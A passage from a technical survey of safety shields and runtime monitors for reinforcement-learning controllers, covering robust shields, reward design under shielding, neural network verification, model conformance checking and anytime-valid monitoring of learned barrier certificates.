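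If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, every policy that obeys the shield respects the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the shield allows every policy that respects the limit in the worst case. They compared this robust shield with one that used single estimated probabilities, on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man. With small and moderate numbers of trials, the single-estimate shield often broke the limit, while the robust shield kept to it. They measured this on only 15 runs per setting, repeated with three random seeds, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measured rates. With few trials, the robust shield also earned less reward, and in one version of Pac-Man the ranges were too wide to construct a shield.

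### Safe sets learned from data

The robust shield tries every action in every state, which is impossible when states are continuous. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, instead assume that the probability of each outcome is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, so data about one state is also informative about similar states. Their method estimates the weights and works backwards from the last of *N* steps. It looks for a set of states from which the system can stay inside the set for all *N* steps with probability at least 1 − ε. It also computes the safe actions in each of those states, which a shield can use directly.

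The guarantee applies to one set chosen in advance, and each backward step needs its own independent data. Engineers would want to reuse the same data to search for a good set and keep updating it during operation. Hashimoto and colleagues describe that version as a practical template that needs further proof before it carries any guarantee. Even the guaranteed version covers only *N* steps. With ε = 1 per cent, a system that repeats the plan 100 times is guaranteed only about a 37 per cent chance of staying in the set throughout.

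When nobody has a model of the environment, *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) learns a finite-state model from observed behaviour and solves a safety game on it. The shield can still allow an unsafe action if the learned model mispredicts the action's consequences.

### What limits shields in practice

The number of states grows very quickly. Jansen and colleagues' version of Pac-Man has about 10^50. They reduced this to about 10^12 by ignoring which dots Pac-Man had eaten, since the dots affect the score but not the danger from ghosts. They then analysed small parts of the game separately and looked only ten steps ahead. The largest shield still took about six hours to compute on one processor core.

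A ten-step horizon is long enough to avoid a single ghost but not to avoid being surrounded. During training on a small board with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4 to 84 per cent. With three ghosts on a larger board, the share rose only from 1 to 7 per cent, and with four ghosts no games were won with or without the shield. A longer horizon would require more computation and give errors in the estimated ghost behaviour more time to accumulate.

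Könighofer and colleagues describe an alternative that analyses only the next few steps while the system runs. No one can predict how long each analysis will take, so this method suits systems that can stop and wait for an answer, unlike a moving car.

A shield also needs information about the system's current state. The *Seaquest* network received only images, but its shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the game's memory. A car's shield has no such source, so it has to rely on the camera network to recognise the truck.

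Even with perfect sensors, the guarantee depends on an accurate environment model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can generate a model of a simulated grid world automatically from its code, but nobody has such code for a public road. In the water tank, a leak that drains 3 litres per second would violate the abstraction. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the system wins if this happens, because the shield only has to guarantee safety in environments that fit the abstraction. From then on, the shield allows every action. Engineers can at least detect when this happens, since it proves that the abstraction is wrong.

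A shield that enforces only a safety rule may prevent the system from finishing its task. Jansen and colleagues suggest relaxing the shield when progress stalls and restoring it once the system makes progress again. In the driving example, lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.25 would allow actions with up to four times the lowest risk, instead of twice. On the crowded road, that raises the permitted collision risk from 2 to 4 per cent, so a car stuck in heavy traffic would be allowed riskier actions where mistakes are most likely.

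## Monitoring and shielding during training

Shields can protect a system while it is still learning, but training raises problems that a finished policy doesn't. A learning network chooses actions partly to explore their effects, so it proposes many unsafe ones. Its policy keeps changing, so earlier test results may no longer apply. The shield's corrections can also become training data and influence what the network learns.

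### What the learner is told about a correction

Suppose the car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. It is on the wet road, travelling at 20 metres per second, 41 metres from the truck. The network proposes accelerating, which needs 42.8 metres, so the shield brakes instead. The car earns a reward of 1 for that control period. Engineers can record this in several ways:

| Method | What the learner receives |
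|---|---|
| Credit the proposed action | "Accelerate" earned 1 |
| Credit the proposed action, with a penalty of 1 | "Accelerate" earned 0 |
| Credit the executed action | "Brake" earned 1 |
| Credit the executed action and punish the proposed one | "Brake" earned 1, "accelerate" earned −1 |

If the learner credits the proposed action without a penalty, it learns to rate accelerating as highly as braking. Alshiekh and colleagues note that this does no harm while the shield is active, because the shield always replaces the unsafe action with a safe one. They also consider penalizing the proposed action, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid it. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training with either method.

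An action-list shield avoids the question because the network chooses only from safe actions, but the learning algorithm must be able to work with such a list. A corrective shield works with any algorithm, but *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* warns that its corrections may bias learning.

### Taking the shield away

A learner depends on its shield if it needs the shield to behave safely and complete its task. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested for this dependence by training 880 agents and running each with the shield on and off. The agents' task was either to balance a pendulum or to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions.

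The next table shows results for the two-dimensional docking task, in which a speed limit tightens as the spacecraft approaches its target. The agents learned with PPO, a common algorithm that learns from the actions its current policy chooses. The shield handed control to a backup controller when the spacecraft was about to leave a precomputed safe set. Each row averages results from ten agents, each tested 100 times.

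| Training method | Docked, shield on | Docked, shield off | Steps over a speed limit, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield or penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No shield, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 of 759 |
| Shield, proposed action credited | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Shield, proposed action penalised | 88% | 89% | 1.2 of 703 |
| Shield, executed action credited | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

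Agents trained with a shield and no penalty broke a speed limit on about two thirds of their steps once the shield was removed, even though their docking rate alone would suggest that they could manage without it. Training with the penalty almost eliminated these violations, but the agents then took three times as long to dock.

Crediting the executed action prevented PPO from improving in almost all the experiments. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the shield's frequent corrections near the boundary kept the agents from exploring alternatives.

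A penalty doesn't always prevent dependence on the shield. When the shield simulated the backup controller instead of using a precomputed safe set, removing it cut the docking rate from 73 to 46 per cent for penalised agents and from 92 to 34 per cent for unpenalised agents. In three dimensions, the penalised agents did as well without the shield as with it. Results also varied between agents that differed only in their random starting values.

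Across all the experiments, penalising violations without a shield was consistently among the best methods. Hamilton and colleagues therefore consider a good reward more important than safe exploration. But using a penalty alone allows violations during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real spacecraft. When training itself must be safe, they recommend combining a shield with a penalty.

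*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a case in which the reward could not replace the shield. Its controllers choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Controllers without a shield needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per run as those with one, because the shield made longer waits possible.

### Shield thresholds in MiniGrid

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, published in June 2026, compared shielded and unshielded training in MiniGrid, a library of simple grid worlds. In one world, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10 per cent chance of slipping north or south, depending on the tile. Its reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. The shield allowed only actions whose risk of eventually ending in lava was at most 1 per cent, or 0.1 per cent in a stricter version. If no action qualified, it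 allowed the least risky ones.

With either threshold, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. The unshielded agents also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

In the other world, an adversary patrolled the grid, and the shield allowed no risk of capture, whatever the adversary did. The shielded agents soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded ones never learned to avoid the adversary reliably and their rewards stayed low. Here the shield improved learning as well as safety, because the agents didn't have to discover by trial and error how to avoid capture.

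These results are averages of five runs in small worlds. The shield's model came from the worlds' own code, so it was unusually accurate. The shield also stayed on, so the experiments don't test whether the agents came to depend on it.

### Safe exploration from images

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, developed a shield for agents that learn from images. Before training the agent, they built an object detector from examples made by pasting one picture of each dangerous object at random positions on a single background. During training, the detector located the dangerous objects, and a controller monitor derived from a KeYmaera X proof checked each proposed action. The agent still received the whole image, so nobody had to label the objects that mattered only for the reward.

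When the monitor rejected an action, the shield substituted a random safe one and credited the result to the proposed action. Suppose the car is 42.4 metres from the truck, where it may brake or hold its speed but not accelerate. If the total future reward is 4 for braking and 6 for holding speed, proposing "accelerate" yields 5 on average, which is less than proposing "hold speed". If the shield always substituted "hold speed", both proposals would yield 6, and the rewards would not discourage the learner from proposing the unsafe action.

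This incentive disappears when only one action is safe. Between 40 and 42 metres, the shield can only brake, so the learner earns the same reward whether it chooses to accelerate or brake. Without an added penalty, the reward does not discourage unsafe choices in the states where they would be most dangerous.

Hunt and colleagues prove that their method never reaches an unsafe state if four assumptions hold. The detector's position errors must stay within a known limit, and the models of the environment and the controller must cover everything that can happen. The system must also start in a safe state and always have a safe action available. They compared the method with ordinary PPO on four tasks, and the table gives medians of at least four runs:

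| Task | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, with shield | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect some objects and avoid others | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow a car at a fixed distance | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clean up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the cleaning task, hitting an obstacle created new messes, which the agent could then clean up for more reward. The shield prevented this exploit without changing the reward function. All four tasks used simple two-dimensional graphics, where a detector can easily meet the accuracy assumption. A detector using camera images of a real road is much less likely to meet it.

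### Rewards based on the safety margin

A penalty for corrections reaches the learner only after it has proposed an unsafe action. Qian and Mitsch proposed in 2023 a reward based on the monitor's safety margin, which can give the learner feedback earlier. At 50 metres and 20 metres per second on the wet road, the car's margin is 10 metres. If the car holds its speed for a second, the margin falls to −10 metres, and the car will crash two seconds later even if it then brakes fully. The margin-based reward starts to fall immediately, half a second before the car can no longer stop in time.

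Adding the margin itself to the reward would change the task, because a car parked 60 metres from the truck would receive 60 in every control period. Engineers can reward the *change* in margin instead. In one period of a tenth of a second at 20 metres per second, full braking then leaves the reward unchanged, holding speed reduces it by 2 and accelerating reduces it by 2.8. Over a whole run, these amounts add up to the final margin minus the starting margin, so the car can't collect extra reward by repeatedly backing away and returning. It still loses some reward by approaching the truck, so the reward for finishing the task has to be larger than that loss.

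*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking for such profitable cycles and testing what happens when the extra reward is deliberately wrong. A learned model that supplies this reward may become inaccurate as the policy reaches states outside the model's training data.

The size and timing of a penalty also matter. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how to change the rewards so that an ordinary learning algorithm, with no separate safety constraint, finds the best safe policy. Suppose, for example, that the car earns between 0 and 1 per step, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward or penalty by 1 per cent. Rewards after the current step are then worth at most 99 in total, so a penalty of 100 for leaving the envelope outweighs anything the car could gain. If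 the penalty comes only with a crash 20 steps later, it is worth about 82 when the car leaves the envelope, and leaving could still be worthwhile if the run continues after the crash.

### Monitoring the learning itself

Engineers may also want to know whether a network has learned enough. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho (2023) designed three monitors for this in *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. All three use the *value* of a state, the total reward expected from following the policy from that state onward, with later rewards counting for less. Their example is a fictional police department that learns where to send a patrol car in each of six hourly shifts. The six shifts and three possible locations give 18 states.

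The first monitor checks whether the learner has enough experience. It estimates the bias and standard deviation of each state's value from the recorded transitions. In the example, it reports success when, in every state, the bias is below 5 per cent of the value and the standard deviation is below 2 per cent. It can't produce a result until the learner has tried every action in every state at least once.

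Another monitor estimates the ratio of the current policy's value to that of the best possible policy. A policy chosen for its results on one set of data usually looks better on that data than it really is, so the monitor uses 5 per cent of the records to find a near-optimal policy and the other 95 per cent to evaluate it. It then calculates a 95 per cent confidence range for the ratio. The police policy passes if the bottom of this range is at least 50 per cent and the top is at least 70 per cent in every state.

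The remaining monitor predicts how long the learner will need to evaluate a new policy. Each full update of the value estimates shrinks the remaining change by a factor of at most

1 − α(1 − γ),

where α is the learning rate and γ is the weight given to the next state's value. With α = 0.75 and γ = 0.5, this factor is 0.625. Rewards range from 0 to 3, so the values can change by at most 6 at first. Getting from 6 down to 0.05 takes log(6/0.05) / log(1/0.625), or about 10.2 updates. At six shifts a night, this comes to 62 transitions. In the simulation, the estimates settled after about 30.

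Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho treat this prediction as a rough estimate, because real experience doesn't update all states evenly. Their methods require a finite list of states, which means they don't yet cover neural networks that work with continuous speeds and distances. A policy that learns well may also drive unsafely, because if the reward ignored the truck, the policy could pass all three checks and still hit it.

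### Checking the finished network

After training, engineers can sometimes prove that a network never needs correcting. VerSAILLE, the method introduced in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, starts from an envelope with a safety proof and the controller monitor derived from it. It then checks whether the network's output passes the monitor's test for every state inside the envelope. If it does, the safety proof also covers the network, for unlimited time and without a monitor running.

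The check is difficult because the test contains nonlinear terms, such as the *v*² in the car's stopping distance, and most network verifiers handle only linear constraints. The accompanying tool approximates these terms with straight segments and passes the simplified problem to an existing verifier. The network's output is a linear function of its input within each region where the verifier finds a possible failure, so the tool can check the original constraints exactly there and discard false alarms.

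The paper applied this to eight neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one for each possible previous advisory. When the other aircraft was flying level, the tool proved two of the networks safe in about 20 minutes each, excluding advisories that report no conflict. For each of the other six, it mapped between 5,259 and 49,428 regions containing counterexamples, which took 3.7 to 5.5 hours. In one case, the advice switched from climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more to descending at that rate, and the two aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. When the other aircraft could climb or descend, even the two networks that had been proved safe in level flight produced counterexamples.

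The networks had 270 neurons each, which was near the limit for this kind of check when the paper appeared in 2024.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* used the same method in 2025 on a car following another in a single lane. The network had learned in a simulator, highway-env, and performed flawlessly there, but the check found 14,917 counterexample regions. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's normal traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking, and 3,593 crashes when the car in front braked hard.

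Cars in the simulator rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond. In 1,000 runs that started in recoverable states but in which a car ahead braked hard, the network crashed 996 times. With either a monitor that triggered a fallback or a shield that chose the network's most probable safe action, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

The researchers then trained a smaller network in traffic where cars often made emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with hard braking, but the check still found 11,059 counterexample regions. Simulations started in these regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with hard braking. The researchers deliberately started from states where the network chose badly, so these counts aren't crash rates, but 1,000 successful runs can miss thousands of avoidable failures. The counts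 for the two networks aren't directly comparable because the second check covered up to five cars instead of two.

In 221 cases, the second network's car crashed even when the researchers made it brake fully, although braking had been proved safe. These crashes came from the simulator, which calculates motion in short time steps, and they disappeared when the researchers shortened the steps. In almost all of these cases, the car still crashed when the network was in control.

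The simulator also differed from the written specification. Its "brake" command originally lowered a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would still speed up, towards a new target of 15. The researchers changed this before training their networks, but other differences remained. The shield was originally meant to check actions only when the world behaved as its model predicted. In this simulator, that condition would have switched the shield off in most states, so the researchers made it check only whether the car was still inside the envelope.

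## Detecting that the model behind the envelope is wrong

A controller monitor can't detect that the environment model overstates what the brakes can do, as it did on the wet road. Detecting this error requires a model monitor, which compares what happens after each action with what the model predicted.

### Comparing the car with its prediction

Suppose engineers computed the envelope for a wet road where full braking slows the car by 5 metres per second every second. Today the road is slicker, and full braking slows the car by only 4. The car brakes fully from 20 metres per second. After a tenth of a second, the model predicts a speed of 19.5, but the car is doing 19.6.

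*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes how a model monitor handles such a step. The monitor starts the model from the previous readings and checks whether the model can produce the new ones. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, extend this to imperfect sensors, where the monitor has to allow for the difference between a reading and the true value. If the speed sensor can be off by 0.2 metres per second, a first reading of 20 means a true speed between 19.8 and 20.2, and the next reading can be off by another 0.2:

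| Time spent braking (s) | Predicted speed (m/s) | Actual speed (m/s) | Readings the model can explain (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.5 | 19.6 | 19.1 to 19.9 |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 18.0 | 17.1 to 17.9 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 14.6 to 15.4 |

Sensor noise can hide the error after a tenth of a second, but after a full second every possible sensor reading would contradict the model. A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings might never raise an alarm, because each step adds just 0.1 to the error.

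A one-second wait may be too long. On this road the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the policy starts braking at 42.8 metres, the car has 24.8 metres left when the monitor raises its alarm a second later, and it needs 32 to stop. It hits the truck at about 7.6 metres per second. If the policy had started braking at 70 metres, the car would have had 52 metres left at the alarm, which is enough to stop.

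A model monitor detects a violation of the model from its physical effects, so it is always at least slightly late. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback controller can recover from a model violation, but only if it takes over at the moment the violation starts. A controller monitor doesn't have this problem, because a shield can replace a bad command before it reaches the brakes.

Engineers can make the model allow for some error. For example, they could let actual braking differ from commanded braking by up to 1 metre per second squared to cover wheel slip. The monitor would then raise no alarm on the slick road. That is safe only if the envelope also assumes the weaker braking and requires 50 metres.

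*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* uses model monitors to choose between several models. The system starts with a set of candidates, each with its own safety proof, and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. It discards a candidate whenever an observed response contradicts it. Suppose the candidates for the car's braking are 8, 5 and 4 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the car at first has to assume that it needs 50 metres to stop. If a second of braking slows it to 12 metres per second, only the first candidate remains, and the assumed stopping distance from 20 metres per second falls to 25 metres. One version of the method favours actions that rule out candidates, such as an early touch of the brakes. The method depends on having an accurate model among the candidates.

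### Covering every recorded trace

Engineers can also test a model against recorded runs before relying on it, which is called *conformance checking*. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) calls a model reachset-conformant if, at every time step, its reachable set contains everything the real system could produce. This condition is necessary and sufficient for a safety result about the model to carry over to the system. Nobody can compute the reachable set of a real car, so engineers instead require every recorded trace to lie inside the predicted sets.

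*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) compares reachset conformance with a stricter condition, trace conformance, which requires the model to reproduce each trace as a whole. Suppose that, in the model, braking reduces speed by between 4 and 5 metres per second each second, at a rate that stays constant during a run. From 20 metres per second, the speed is between 19.5 and 19.6 after one control period and between 19.0 and 19.2 after two. A trace that goes from 19.6 to 19.0 lies inside both ranges, so it passes the reachset check. It fails the trace check because the second step would need a rate of 6, which the model doesn't allow. Trace conformance is harder to achieve, but it also transfers rules about the order of events, such as those in linear temporal logic, from the model to the system. A third condition,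 simulation conformance, requires the model to reproduce the system's internal states as well as its outputs.

The method keeps the engineers' equations and adds enough uncertainty, such as sensor noise or small disturbances, for the model to cover every recorded trace. A linear program finds the smallest amounts needed. In one test, the real pendulum was 5 per cent longer than the modelled one, and the method accounted for the difference by adding uncertainty instead of correcting the length.

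A finite number of traces can't prove that a model covers all future ones, but it can limit how many the model is likely to miss. If the method adjusts *d* amounts of uncertainty using *n* traces, the model covers a new trace with an average probability of at least

1 − *d*/(*n* + 1).

For the pendulum, *d* is 5, so 500 traces give an average coverage of at least 99 per cent. Lützow and colleagues also bound the coverage of an individual model. With 500 traces, the chance that a model covers less than 95 per cent of new traces is below one in a million. Raising the 95 per cent to 98 per cent with the same confidence takes about 1,160 traces. When they fitted 2,400 pendulum models to smaller sets of traces, 5 models fell short of a bound that allowed for 24 failures.

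Like the guarantee of a conformal margin, these bounds hold only if new traces come from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

### Checking a disturbance bound in flight

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac et al., 2017) describes a way to check a model's assumptions while the system operates. The model includes a *disturbance*, the difference between the predicted acceleration and the real one. A Gaussian process, a statistical method, uses measurements at some states to estimate a range for the disturbance at every state. The framework then computes the safe set for the worst disturbance in that range.

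Recomputing the safe set can take minutes. In the meantime, each new measurement updates the estimated disturbance, and the system calculates the probability that the disturbance at its current state is still within the old range. If this probability falls below a threshold, a safe controller takes over.

Suppose the range for the car is −1 to 1 metre per second squared, and the disturbance initially has a 95 per cent probability of being within it. After the car brakes lightly a few times, the estimate of the disturbance moves to 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The probability that the disturbance is within the range is now about 75 per cent. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the safe controller would take over, even though the estimate is still inside the range.

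This check covers only the current state. Fisac and colleagues also describe a check that limits the risk over all future time. It works if the range is right along just one complete boundary that the system would have to cross to reach danger. For the car, that could be every state with a stopping margin of exactly 3 metres. The probability that the range is right along the whole boundary is hard to calculate, because current numerical methods could handle only about 25 points on it.

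The local check was tested on a small drone that had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. In one flight, the drone computed a new disturbance range from only 10 seconds of data, and the range was too narrow. Measurements soon approached the edge of the range, and the safe controller kept the drone away from the floor until it had computed a better range from 20 seconds of data.

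In another experiment, the researchers switched on a fan during the flight. Without the check, the drone hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, the safe controller took over and the drone avoided the windy area for the rest of the flight. The fan's effect grew as the drone descended, so the drone could measure the wind before it was in serious danger.

### Testing at every step

A model that covers 99 per cent of cases will sometimes be wrong even if nothing has changed, so one wrong prediction is weak evidence of a change. Engineers need a rule for how many wrong predictions are too many, and the monitor has to apply it continuously.

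An ordinary statistical test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate keeps to that rate only if engineers run it once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. If they run it on 20 separate batches, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. If they instead repeat the test on one growing record, the probability of a false alarm approaches 1 as the record grows.

An *evidence process* avoids this by treating the test as a bet against the model. Suppose the model predicts that the speed reading falls outside its expected range on 1 per cent of steps. The engineers want to detect a rate of 5 per cent. The evidence starts at 1. Each violation of the range multiplies it by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and each normal step multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the model is right, the average multiplier is

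0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1,

so the bet is fair. A gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. Otherwise, playing until the money reached £20 would be profitable on average. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5 per cent, however long the monitor runs. This result is called Ville's inequality, and tests based on it are *anytime-valid*.

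Two violations in a row raise the evidence from 1 to 25, which is above the threshold of 20 and triggers the alarm. If violations really occur on 5 per cent of steps, the logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of 0.041 per step. At that rate it reaches log 20, about 3.0, in roughly 73 steps, or just over seven seconds for the car.

Whether the evidence tends to grow depends on the choice of bet as well as the true rate. With these multipliers, it tends to grow only if the true rate is above about 2.5 per cent. If the true rate is 2 per cent, the evidence tends to shrink, even though that is twice the predicted rate.

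### Monitoring a learned barrier

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to barrier functions learned from data. Its barrier, *B*, works in the opposite direction from the barrier *h* described earlier. *B* is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and must not increase on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a system that starts with *B* = 0.02 has at least a 98 per cent chance of staying safe forever.

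The monitor checks whether *B* rises on average when it shouldn't. After each step, it multiplies the evidence by 1 + λ × (change in *B*), where λ is the size of the bet. If *B* rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and λ is 5, the evidence grows by 10 per cent. This calculation doesn't require a model of the system. The monitor must set λ before it measures the change, and λ can be at most 1/*B* so that the evidence can't become negative.

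Cao and colleagues compare two ways of choosing λ. The *direct* rule always uses 1/*B*, which makes the evidence equal to the current barrier value divided by the starting value. With a 5 per cent false-alarm limit, it raises an alarm when *B* has grown 20-fold. If *B* starts at 0.1, it has to reach 2 before the alarm, although a value of 1 may already mean the system is unsafe. The *adaptive* rule bets more when *B* has been rising recently and nothing when it has been falling. It gives old changes less weight, because an earlier fall could otherwise hide a later rise.

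They also vary the alarm threshold over time. In a run of 400 steps, their *patient* threshold falls from about 1,090 to 20. It prevents alarms over brief fluctuations at the start and keeps the false-alarm limit at 5 per cent. Their *impatient* threshold rises from about 7.4 to 20, which raises the limit to 13.6 per cent.

The tests used 1,000 starting states per system and 1,000 runs from each. The first system had a barrier that had been proved valid. The second was an oscillator whose barrier was valid until a disturbance was added at step 100. The third was an oscillator with a neural controller and a neural barrier that was invalid from the start. For the valid barrier, the table gives the highest alarm rate from any starting state. For the invalid ones, it gives the share of starting states from which the alarm rate exceeded the false-alarm limit.

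| Threshold | Valid barrier, adaptive / direct | Disturbed oscillator, adaptive / direct | Neural barrier, adaptive / direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 3.5% / 11.4% | 82.6% / 18.1% | 80.6% / 28.4% |
| Constant | 0.9% / 4.8% | 82.1% / 18.1% | 79.0% / 24.0% |
| Patient | 0.1% / 0.2% | 79.9% / 17.9% | 78.4% / 23.8% |

Both rules stayed within the limit when the barrier was valid, and a second system with a valid barrier produced no alarms. The adaptive rule detected the invalid barriers from far more starting states. The direct rule was better only in a few places. From some starting states of the disturbed oscillator it raised an alarm on every run, while the adaptive rule reached at most 92 per cent with the constant threshold. For the neural barrier, the highest detection rates were 69.4 per cent for the direct rule and 96.3 per cent for the adaptive one. Averaging several fixed bets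 didn't help much, and detected invalid barriers from at most 22.4 per cent of starting states.

Detection also took time. The evidence against the neural barrier took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, and runs of 100 steps produced no alarms.

### Stopping at the alarm and retraining

Cao and colleagues then tested the effects of stopping the system at the alarm and of using the recorded runs to correct it. One test system was a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack, and it counted as unsafe if it left a box-shaped workspace. The researchers introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's movement commands by 90 degrees or pushing its hand with a constant force, and ran each fault from ten starting states per task, for a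 total of 180 runs. The oscillators used the patient threshold and a million runs each, and the arm used the impatient threshold.

| System | Result | No stop | Stop at alarm | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed oscillator | Alarm | 47.3% | 47.3% | 0% |
| | Unsafe | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural barrier | Alarm | 46.7% | 46.7% | 0% |
| | Unsafe | 42.9% | 22.7% | 0.04% |
| Robot arm | Alarm | 76.1% | 76.1% | 18.3% |
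| | Unsafe | 46.1% | 10.6% | 0.6% |
| | Task completed | 6.7% | 5.6% | 56.1% |

The monitor raised an alarm on almost half of the disturbed oscillator's runs, but the oscillator never became unsafe. An alarm is evidence that the barrier's guarantee no longer holds, but the system may still be in no danger. A system can also move toward danger without producing enough evidence against the barrier to raise an alarm.

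Stopping the arm cut its unsafe runs from 83 to 19. In many of those 19, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or under two seconds, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence. The monitor also stopped harmless runs. When the fault was a push of 10 newtons, the arm never left the workspace, but the monitor stopped it in 15 of 30 runs, and completed tasks fell from 12 to 10. The monitor raised no alarms in 30 runs without a fault, which is encouraging because the arm's settings guaranteed only a false-alarm rate below about 27 per cent.

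Later alarms prevented fewer accidents but left more data for the correction:

| Threshold | Alarm | Unsafe with stop | Unsafe after correction | Completed after correction | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 76.1% | 10.6% | 0.6% | 56.1% | 2.6 s |
| Constant | 72.8% | 22.2% | 2.2% | 62.2% | 3.2 s |
| Patient | 35.0% | 36.1% | 1.1% | 59.4% | 2.5 s |

The median warning covers only runs in which an alarm came before the arm left the workspace. The effect of early alarms is clearest in the bowl task. With commands rotated by 137 or 180 degrees, the impatient threshold ended the recorded runs so early that the corrected arm completed 1 of 20 tasks, compared with 16 under the constant threshold.

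For the oscillator with the neural barrier, the correction retrained both the barrier and the policy. For the disturbed oscillator, which has no controller, it retrained only the barrier. For the arm, it left the network unchanged and used three extra runs to fit a linear formula that adjusts the network's commands. A linear formula can largely undo rotated commands and constant pushes, so the improvement may not extend to other faults.

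The barrier and monitor together took 0.43 milliseconds per step. However, the arm's barrier used 134 exact values from the simulator, including object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate from its cameras.

The false-alarm limit applies to each run separately. With a limit of 5 per cent, at least one false alarm in 100 runs could be almost certain. Engineers can divide the 5 per cent among the runs, but the threshold then rises from 20 to 2,000 and the monitor takes longer to detect real errors.

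None of this limits missed violations. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) limit them by using conformal prediction to warn test pilots a quarter of a second before an aircraft exceeds a limit on sideways acceleration. They calibrate the alarm on simulated flights with varied aircraft parameters. The guarantee holds only if the real aircraft is like another draw from that simulation.

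### Checking a neural certificate just ahead of the system

A barrier function can also be wrong even if the model is right, because a neural network learned it imperfectly. Checking it everywhere beforehand may take too long. If a check needs 100 grid points per variable, a system with six variables needs 10^12 points, while a single path through that space needs only about 100.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check the barrier only where the system could go next. At each step, their monitor uses the model and the limits on the controller's commands to compute a region containing every state the system could reach within a set time. If this region includes an unsafe state, the monitor searches for the barrier's boundary between that state and the current one. The barrier network is linear within small pieces of the state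 space, so the monitor can check each piece of the boundary exactly, then move on to its neighbours. If a piece fails the check, the monitor triggers a fail-safe response.

A positive verdict provably guarantees a valid barrier for a chosen time ahead, provided each check finishes before the next reading arrives. The check has to extend two reading intervals further ahead to allow for its own computing time.

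The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another one. For a barrier network with eight layers of 16 neurons, a full check beforehand had not finished after two hours. The monitor found violations in that network and took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, within the control interval of 100 milliseconds. A network with 16 such layers had failed the full check. The monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs when it looked four seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A longer horizon gives more warning, but it also includes more states that the satellite will never reach.

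This monitor relies on the model being correct. On the slick road, it would check the barrier against braking of 5 metres per second squared and could approve a barrier that fails at 4. The test by Cao and colleagues uses observed changes instead, so it could detect that error, but only after the car had started to brake.

### Errors that leave no trace

A monitor can't find an error in the model if the system never visits the states where the error matters. Suppose the model predicts that a car will brake at 5 metres per second squared, but the brakes can manage only 4. On a 10 per cent climb, gravity slows the car by almost another 1, so its speed follows the prediction and the model monitor passes every step. The error shows only once the road levels out. Looking ahead doesn't help, because the monitor predicts the car's braking on the level road with the same faulty model.

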